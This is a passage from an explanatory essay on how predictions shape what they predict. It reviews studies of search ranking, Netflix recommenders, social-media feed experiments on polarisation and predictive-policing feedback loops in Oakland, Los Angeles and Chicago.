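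The experiment also found signs that Google's ranking predicts what people want. Google's first choice got more clicks at the top of the page than its second or third choice got when the extension moved it there. But in every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, they would therefore have confirmed almost any of these orders, which is why the researchers describe the orders as close to performatively stable.

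The experiment does not show how many of the 24% who clicked the result in second place would have found it anyway, because second place is also prominent and the experiment never removed the result.

The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample is not representative. However, the Commission's investigation found a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches. The changes were occasional, and as far as the researchers could tell, participants did not notice them. If a search engine permanently put poorer results at the top, people might learn to look further down or switch to a rival, and position would then matter less.

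### What personalisation adds at Netflix

Netflix attributes about 80% of viewing hours to its recommendations. As with clicks on Amazon, this figure includes viewing that would have happened anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much people would watch if Netflix used a different recommender. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor there.

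They modelled the daily choices of about 2 million American users among about 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a user picks one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal to her is the sum of how well it fits her tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random term. The model estimates her tastes from what she has watched, and the size of the bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on her homepage.

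To separate taste from the bonus, the researchers needed similar users who had seen different recommendations. Such users exist because Netflix's system randomly varies its recommendations in order to learn. The researchers controlled for the information the system had about each user and treated the remaining differences in recommendations as random. If the system had information about people's tastes that their model lacked, the model would attribute some of the effect of taste to the recommendation.

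They then simulated three simpler recommenders. One shows everyone the most popular titles, and another picks titles at random. The third uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each title with a short list of numbers and recommends the titles that match the user best. Netflix used this type of method about ten years ago.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
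|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, which is higher when a few titles dominate.

By this estimate, 84% of engagement would remain if Netflix recommended titles at random. Recommendations may cause more than the other 16%, because randomly chosen titles still get the bonus for being on the homepage, and the researchers do not report a simulation with no recommendations. The fall could also be larger than 16% in practice. The estimate is based on recommendations keeping their usual influence, but users might soon stop trusting a page of random titles.

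### Foreseen or caused?

Zielnicki and colleagues also compare how likely users are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The figures in the table are invented, but their proportions are nearly the same as the study's.

| Plays per 1,000 users | Title not recommended | Title recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
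| Users the system chooses | 16 | 30 |

The gap to explain is 30 − 1 = 29 plays, and the researchers divide it into three parts:

- Selection is 16 − 1 = 15 plays. The users whom the system chose were more likely to watch the title anyway. In the study, this was 51.3% of the gap.
- Exposure is 3 − 1 = 2 plays, the effect of showing the title to average users. This was 6.8%.
- Targeting is (30 − 16) − (3 − 1) = 12 plays, the additional effect of showing the title to the chosen users instead of average ones. This was 41.9%.

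The targeting part of the gain also depends on displaying the title, so the 6.8% is not the whole effect of display. Of the 30 plays in the example, 16 would have happened anyway and the recommendation caused 14. The researchers attribute most of the gain from recommending to targeting because showing the same recommendation to average users would have caused only 2 plays, but an equally good prediction would have caused none if Netflix had not displayed the title.

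The size of the targeting part depends partly on the model's form. For a given title and position, the model gives every user the same bonus, but its formula turns that bonus into a larger increase in the chance of watching for people who were already fairly likely to watch. For example, a bonus that doubles the odds raises a 1% chance to about 2% and a 10% chance to about 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the model does not let some users respond more to recommendations than others with the same tastes.

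The model was checked against a five-week experiment, with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made certain categories, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the model captures how people switch between titles when their recommendations change. It is weaker support for the three-way split, which the experiment did not test directly, and for the simulations of entirely different recommenders, which involve much larger changes than the experiment did.

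In the model, selection, exposure and targeting account for roughly equal shares of the gap for matrix factorisation. The estimated effect of targeting is largest for moderately popular titles. Very popular titles appeal to almost everyone, and the audience for very obscure ones may be too small to find.

### Which titles gain from a better recommender

A separate Netflix experiment tested the effect of improving the recommender, and did not rely on a model of how users choose. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One randomly chosen group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each update as Netflix introduced it. All six authors worked at Netflix during the project.

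The updates moved recommendations away from the most-watched 5% of titles, mainly towards the next 45%, and viewing shifted in the same direction. The least-watched half of the catalogue barely gained. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays, perhaps because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started.

Subscribers in the updated group watched 0.37% more hours, watched something on 0.21% more days and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. Subscribers also found more titles they kept watching, but the average title they played seems to have suited them about as well as before.

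Because Netflix assigned subscribers at random, this is strong evidence that the updates changed what people watched. It is less clear how much of the change came from greater accuracy, because some updates changed the weight the system gave to different user actions, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and others added separate ranking models for particular parts of the interface.

Aridor and colleagues think the system became better at matching moderately popular titles to the right people. They suggest that recommenders fall back on hits when they have too little information about a user's interest in anything else, and that better methods extract more from the same data. Hits already reach the people who want them, while obscure titles still produce too little data for better methods to help much. This explanation fits the results, and none of the updates was designed to favour titles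 of a particular popularity, but the experiment combined too many changes to isolate the reason.

### When the displayed prediction is false

At Netflix, recommendations had more effect when the system targeted the right people. But a prediction can also influence people when it is wrong, especially if they can see it. MovieLens, a film recommendation site from the University of Minnesota, predicts how many stars a user will give a film. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in which the site showed users predictions, some of them deliberately false, while they rated films. Users tended to shift their ratings towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate.

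*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) studies the influence of recommendations as anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen. In personal injury cases, for example, the amount a plaintiff asks for can affect the award.

Anchoring makes a wrong prediction look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film three stars if she saw no prediction. The site shows her a prediction of four, and she moves a third of the way towards it, to 3.3. The site's error now appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1. If the site then trains on her rating, it will overestimate how much people with similar tastes like the film. Cosley and colleagues likewise point out that opinions influenced by a recommender may be less useful for making recommendations to others.

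A viewer who gives a film a higher rating after seeing the site's prediction doesn't necessarily like the film more. She may have been undecided between three and four stars and taken the prediction as a hint about how to use the scale. Whether seeing a prediction can have a lasting effect on someone's opinion is a separate question.

Users could also tell when the site manipulated its predictions. According to *Good ratings gone bad*, Innovations Report's account of the same experiments, users lost trust in a system that gave false ratings, so a site that kept displaying them might gradually lose its influence.

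## Do recommendation loops change tastes and opinions?

Suppose a viewer watches a video in favour of gun control, and the next day her home page offers her several more. The platform may now be showing her fewer videos opposing it. She may start to pick videos supporting gun control even when plenty of others are available, and she may come to support gun control more strongly. People who worry about "filter bubbles" often treat these three changes as one, but any of them can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

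To show that a recommender narrows what a user sees, researchers have to compare her page with the one she would have had without the recommender. A page full of like-minded videos is not enough evidence, because she may subscribe only to like-minded channels. To show that past recommendations changed what users choose later, researchers have to offer the same options to people whose past recommendations differed, since almost anyone will watch more gun-control videos if the page contains more of them. To show that recommendations changed people's beliefs, researchers have to vary the recommendations at random and then ask people what they think.

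### Loops in simulation

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round while new items kept arriving. Each user knew almost exactly how much she would enjoy an item, but she favoured items near the top of her list. An item in tenth place kept only 16% of its appeal, so she would choose an item worth 0.3 to her in first place over one worth 0.9 in tenth. The recommenders then trained on these choices.

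The researchers paired similar users and measured how far their histories overlapped, dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common have an overlap of 4/16, or 25%. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations, made with full knowledge of what everyone would enjoy. When a recommender trained only once, users' choices overlapped slightly more than under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon faded. When it retrained every round, the excess kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every method except random recommendations. The users who enjoyed their items least tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

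This simulation shows how retraining could narrow what people see and choose. It cannot show that people come to want different things, because the researchers fixed the users' tastes at the start. The users also had to pick something every round, so those who got poor recommendations could not leave the site.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose tastes can change as she responds to recommendations. In the simplest case, her interest in an item rises by a small step when she clicks on it and falls by the same step when she ignores it. If her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. If it is −1, she clicks 27% of the time, and her interest tends to fall. The paper proves that under rules like this, her interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from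 where it began if the system keeps showing her the item, even when the system picks items at random.

The recommender affects how quickly this happens. A system given the user's exact current interests, which always showed her the five items she liked most, drove her interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from her clicks. Random recommendations were slowest. Accuracy alone does not speed up the change, since a system with the same information that showed items at random would have changed her interests no faster than the random system did. The fastest system did not use her current interests and picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click.

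Jiang and colleagues suggest slowing the process by constantly adding new items and limiting how often the system shows each one. But the runaway interest results from the rule they chose for how a user's interest changes. People also tire of songs they hear too often, and in a simulation where repetition bored the user, her interest would move back towards the middle.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

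In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran with 4,965 American users, without the company's involvement.

At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September, and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. This let the researchers measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

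| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
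| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on changed all five outcomes by more than chance would easily explain, but switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That is a little over half the shift that the opinionated writing assistants produced in one sitting.

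Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants, to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both (32% and 33%). The algorithmic feed had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed) and fewer by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

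The algorithm raised the conservative share of Democrats' political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, so they saw more of the other side, which a simple filter bubble would not produce. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. But the algorithm also gave both groups more posts from activists on their own side.

### From a recommendation to a later feed

The researchers also checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological one. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off did not noticeably change the kinds of account people followed.

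Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed, which the algorithm does not control. Gauthier and colleagues therefore looked at the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not, a difference of nine percentage points. There was no such difference before the experiment. Few people supplied these feeds, and the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

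The experiment thus found a loop in which recommendations changed behaviour and that behaviour shaped the later feed: the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, some people followed those activists, and their posts would keep arriving after the algorithm was turned off. It is less clear that anyone's tastes had changed. A follow takes one click and lasts until the user cancels it, so someone who followed an activist in August would still see his posts in September, whether or not she would have chosen to follow him again.

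These lasting follows could explain why only switching the algorithm on had an effect. People who have used the algorithm for years already follow accounts it showed them, and they keep following those accounts when they move to the chronological feed. The opinions in the table fit this explanation, since people new to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. The switching-off experiment had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain its lack of effect. Its published result is precise enough to make a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely.

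But the researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they had to infer how long its effect lasts from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have affected both their choice of feed and their reaction to the algorithm. The experiment also does not establish that the new follows changed people's opinions. Follows and opinions changed in the same group, but the posts that the algorithm added could have persuaded people directly.

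### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation, which matches the result of switching the algorithm off on X.

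Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter-bubble idea more directly. The median American user got 50.4% of the content in her feed from friends, pages and groups that shared her politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. (These figures do not show what the algorithm contributed, because people choose their own friends.)

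For three months, the researchers ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The final sample had 23,377 people.

| Source of content seen | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. People with altered feeds also partly offset the change, because they were more likely than people with normal feeds to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they did see.

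This is strong evidence that reducing like-minded content for three months does little to people's politics, but weaker evidence about how they formed their views, since most had presumably used Facebook for years. The intervention also didn't target political content specifically. The researchers demoted all posts from like-minded friends, and political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. They chose not to test adding like-minded content, partly for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that this might have had a larger effect.

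### Bots and altered recommendations on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether YouTube's recommendations make people's viewing more partisan. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar.

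The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for viewers of centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page, especially for accounts with longer histories.

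These results count against the claim that YouTube was pulling viewers towards extremes in the early 2020s, after it changed its recommender in 2019. They do not show what people would have watched on a site with no recommendations, because earlier recommendations had probably led the real viewers to some of their videos and might even have given them their taste for such videos. An automated account has no tastes or opinions, so it can show what the system recommends but not how those recommendations would change a person.

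*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested real people on a website that resembled YouTube. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the earlier simulation. After each video about gun control or the minimum wage, participants chose from four recommendations. Some were offered two videos from each side, while others were offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

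The one-sided recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the page offered more videos from one side. The change in what people watched was therefore no larger than the change in their options, so it isn't evidence that their tastes changed.

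Opinions hardly moved either. Across three experiments, the researchers found only two detectable effects on policy views, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth, people who watched increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage changed their minds no more than people who watched videos of constant extremity. But the average session in the first three experiments lasted only 23 minutes, so those experiments provide little evidence about a loop that runs for months.

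### Moving particular posts

Other researchers have changed which posts people see without changing the platform's algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange X's algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model checked posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension pushed down posts with at least four of these signs. In another, it added more such posts to the feed.

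The experiments altered feeds for a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. While using the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness if they saw fewer hostile posts and more if they saw extra ones, but the survey afterwards found no lasting difference in emotions.

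*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added news from a range of sources. Together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered the researchers' combined index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers detected no change in knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

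An effect this small, on one of ten main outcomes, would be weak evidence alone, but all five methods had effects in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. With the new rankings, people reported slightly worse experiences and spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but surprisingly they spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X.

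The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* summarises a more artificial experiment, in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of just three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Posts approved by people with the same politics as the participants left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other selection did. Participants also rated these posts as more insightful. A platform that correctly predicts what people will like and shows it to them could therefore mislead them and still be rated well, although the experiment measured beliefs only immediately after reading.

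### Why the results differ

The length of an experiment explains little of the disagreement. One week of altered posts on X changed how people felt about the other party, while three months of fewer like-minded posts on Facebook did not. The effect in the six-month experiment was no larger than in the one-week experiment. Length may matter more for the YouTube results, although the choice of opening video alone moved some moderates' opinions within a single session.

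Differences between platforms probably matter more. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so rearranging a feed on X affects far more political content. But this difference cannot explain why X users' opinions changed when the algorithm was switched on but not when it was switched off.

Earlier exposure is the best explanation for that so far. It also fits the Facebook results, since the Meta experiments took things away from existing users and never introduced the algorithm to people who had been without it. But there is some evidence against it. If years of use had already fixed people's views and habits, newer users might have responded more when their feeds changed, but Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

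Removing content can still work after earlier exposure, since Piccardi and colleagues warmed people's feelings by doing so. The results may differ because different posts disappeared. A chronological feed still shows posts by every activist the user follows, whereas their extension pushed down hostile posts regardless of who wrote them, cutting exposure to them by 91%. On Facebook, demoting like-minded sources reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw.

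These findings don't settle whether more accurate predictions change people more. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts as well as posts with many likes and comments. If it was predicting engagement and conservative posts attracted more of it, the change in opinions was a side effect of acting on those predictions. If engineers had given conservative posts extra weight, prediction may have contributed little to the change. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, but they also cite research that found the algorithm favouring right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

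*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes a way to investigate this from outside a platform. The researchers calculated what mix of Republican and Democratic videos TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public measures of engagement, such as views, likes and shares. They compared this with the mix that automated accounts received. A gap suggests that something besides general popularity affects the recommendations. The gap could still come from the platform's predictions about individual users, which outsiders cannot see.

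The reranking experiments separate prediction from display more cleanly, because the extension rearranged posts after the platform had made its predictions. People's feelings changed even though the researchers had not changed the accuracy of those predictions. The reverse experiment would be to improve a recommender's accuracy without changing its goals, then ask people for their opinions. Netflix's test of an updated recommender came closest, but it did not isolate the effect of accuracy or measure subscribers' beliefs.

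## Do predictive policing systems confirm their own forecasts?

A police department has no complete count of crime, unlike a video platform, which can count every minute its visitors watch. The department learns of an offence only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, so its records depend on where officers go as well as on what people do.

Suppose people commit 1,000 drug offences a month in each of two districts, and officers discover 5% of them in both. Software then forecasts more drug crime in the northern district. The department sends extra patrols there, and officers discover 10% of that district's offences. The records now show 100 offences in the north and 50 in the south. These records match the forecast, although people in both districts commit as many offences as before. A model trained on those records will forecast more crime in the north again.

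A forecast can change the record of behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Fybish and Susnjak call this a model feedback loop. They distinguish it from an outcome feedback loop, in which the forecast changes the behaviour, as when a bank's interest rates help cause the defaults it predicts. Patrols may discover more offences and also deter some, so recorded crime could rise while actual crime falls.

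### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used forecasting software for drug crime. To estimate drug use without police data, they used a 2011 national health survey that asks people about their drug use. They applied its results to a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

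Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 two mostly poor and non-white areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software, on the police's drug-crime records. It divides a city into squares and forecasts a crime rate for each. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for square n at time t:

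λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the square's background rate. Each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ, adds a boost of θω, which fades at rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, the boost halves about every seven days. The formula uses no information about race, but every recorded crime raises the forecast for its square, whether a resident reported it or a patrol found it.

For each day of 2011, the researchers noted which squares the algorithm would have picked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came from the pattern in the old records and not from feedback, because the simulated patrols did not find any additional crime.

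To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime in every square the algorithm targeted, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the squares the algorithm had already picked.

The survey estimates place drug users where they live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the researchers' organisation, replies to this objection in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates were wrong. This is correct, because extra discoveries raise later forecasts wherever drug use occurs. But the result depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose rather than measured. The study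 also used no forecasts that a police force had received, as The Markup (2021) noted.

### Two districts and an urn

In 2018, Ensign and colleagues explained mathematically why such a loop can keep reinforcing itself. They used an urn of coloured balls to model a city with two districts and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded offence in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she discovers an offence, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The more recorded crime a district has, the more often she goes there.

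Suppose first that the districts have equal crime, so that half of all visits to either one lead to a discovery. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black. After 100 visits, she will on average have found 30 offences in 60 visits to the north and 20 in 40 visits to the south. The urn then holds 90 red balls and 60 black, so the north still has 60%. However long this continues, that average does not move towards the true share of 50%. In any single run, early luck pushes the share up or down before it settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

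Now suppose police discover crime on 60% of visits to the north and 50% of visits to the south. The north's fair share of the records would be 60/110, or 54.5%. Ensign and colleagues show that its share instead tends towards 100%, however small the difference between the districts. The north gets more visits because it has more recorded crime, and each visit there is also more likely to add to the record.

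The table shows a faster version, in which a department with 100 patrols divides them according to the previous round's discoveries alone.

| Round | Patrols in the north | Found in the north | Found in the south | North's share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 54.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 59.0 | 35.4 | 20.5 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 63.3 | 38.0 | 18.3 | 67.5% |
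| 12 | 88.1 | 52.9 | 5.9 | 89.9% |

The first round gives the right answer because patrols are evenly divided. After that, the department mistakes the results of extra patrols for extra crime.

How fast this happens depends on how much old data the model keeps. The original urn keeps every ball, so each new discovery matters less. If it started with 50 balls of each colour and the department made 100 visits a day, the north's share would take more than a thousand years to reach 90%. For small differences in crime, the theorem alone does not give us reason to expect a runaway within the life of a real system.

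The takeover is immediate if the department sends every patrol to whichever district has the most recorded crime. With 51 offences in the north and 49 in the south, all the patrols go north, where they find more offences. They find none in the south, even if it has twice as much crime. The forecast that the north has more crime is performatively stable. Unlike the bank, which saw every default, the department cannot correct its forecast by retraining, because its data leave out the offences that patrols don't discover.

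Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts regardless of where the patrols go. Suppose that, in each round, residents report 60 offences in the north and 50 in the south, and the department adds these to the offences its 100 patrols discover. The north's share of the records then settles at 56.8%, close to the correct 54.5%. If residents report only 12 offences in the north and 10 in the south, the share settles at 64.9%. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can reduce runaway feedback but cannot remove it by themselves.

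Reports can also introduce error. Lum and Isaac point out that communities differ in how much they trust the police and in the share of crimes they report. If residents of the south reported 25 offences instead of 50, the north's share would settle at 73%.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to discoveries in places that get more patrols. In the two-district case, the department keeps each discovered offence with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose 70 patrols go north and find 42 offences, while 30 go south and find 15. The north then has 74% of the raw discoveries. The department keeps 30% of the northern discoveries (12.6 on average) and 70% of the southern ones (10.5), which gives the north 54.5%, the correct share. This changes only the software's input data, so a department could do it without knowing how the software works.

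The correction works only if every district gets some patrols, because weighting cannot account for offences in a place where nobody looked. It also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice and record a given offence in either district. If officers search more people per patrol in the north, the corrected records will still overstate crime there.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

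Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time. Either the algorithm's map or a police analyst's map was chosen at random each day, and officers did not know which they had. The table gives totals for the three divisions, with one division's figures scaled to allow for an unequal number of days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
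|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black people's share of these arrests | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino people's share of these arrests | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

(The arrest figures cover Black, Latino and white people only.)

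The algorithm's map did not detectably change the ethnic mix of arrests across the divisions. Arrests roughly doubled inside the boxes, but so did reported crime. The researchers conclude that the algorithm had simply picked places with more crime. That is reasonable, but their definition of reported crime does not clearly exclude offences that officers discovered themselves. If it includes them, extra patrols could have increased both numbers.

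Black people made up 49% of arrests inside the analysts' boxes and 56% inside the algorithm's. After allowing for differences between the divisions, a gap in ethnic mix this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), but a few hundred arrests are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were already biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

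The trial did not test the loop in the Oakland simulation, because its algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which mostly come from victims, and not arrests. The extra arrests inside the algorithm's boxes therefore did not raise its later forecasts. Random assignment by day would also have hidden a loop that built up over months, because both maps drew on the same history of crime and patrols.

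The patrols may have changed behaviour as well as records. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts. A forecast of burglary partly negates itself if it brings patrols that prevent burglary.

### Chicago's list

Chicago police used the Strategic Subject List to forecast who would be involved in gun violence. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version, which named 426 people in March 2013. The model identified people whom police had arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with one of that victim's co-arrestees, and estimated each person's risk of being killed.

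The department gave commanders little guidance on how to use the list, and most told officers to contact the people on it. Lum and Isaac describe a visit in which a police commander warned one of these people, a 22-year-old man with no violent criminal record, not to commit any further crimes.

Because the department would not choose people for the list at random, Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with people who had similar risk scores and arrest histories but were not on it, and tracked both groups for a year. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to have recorded contact with the police, and an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That last estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group.

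The researchers found little sign that the list made people more likely to shoot someone. The extra contact with police did not explain the arrests either. The department's explanation was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list changed whom police arrested but not who fired a gun. It may have helped police catch guilty people who would otherwise have escaped, which would make the record more accurate, or it may have drawn suspicion to the wrong people. Arrest figures cannot settle this because they do not show who was guilty.

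The first version forecast who would become a victim, so an arrest could not confirm its forecasts. Later versions forecast whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting. If police identify the offender by making an arrest, an arrest prompted by a high score makes the forecast count as correct.

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), these later models also based scores partly on arrests, including those that never led to a conviction. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, but someone who had been shot and never arrested did not. By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had scores. From March 2015, officers included scores in arrest reports, and commanders may have used them to help select people for tougher prosecution.

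An arrest could therefore raise a score, which could lead to another arrest. But the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not affect them during that period. It ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

### Which steps have researchers observed?

The evidence from Los Angeles and Chicago covers the earlier steps of the loop better than the later ones.

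| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Forecasts direct police attention | Observed in both cities |
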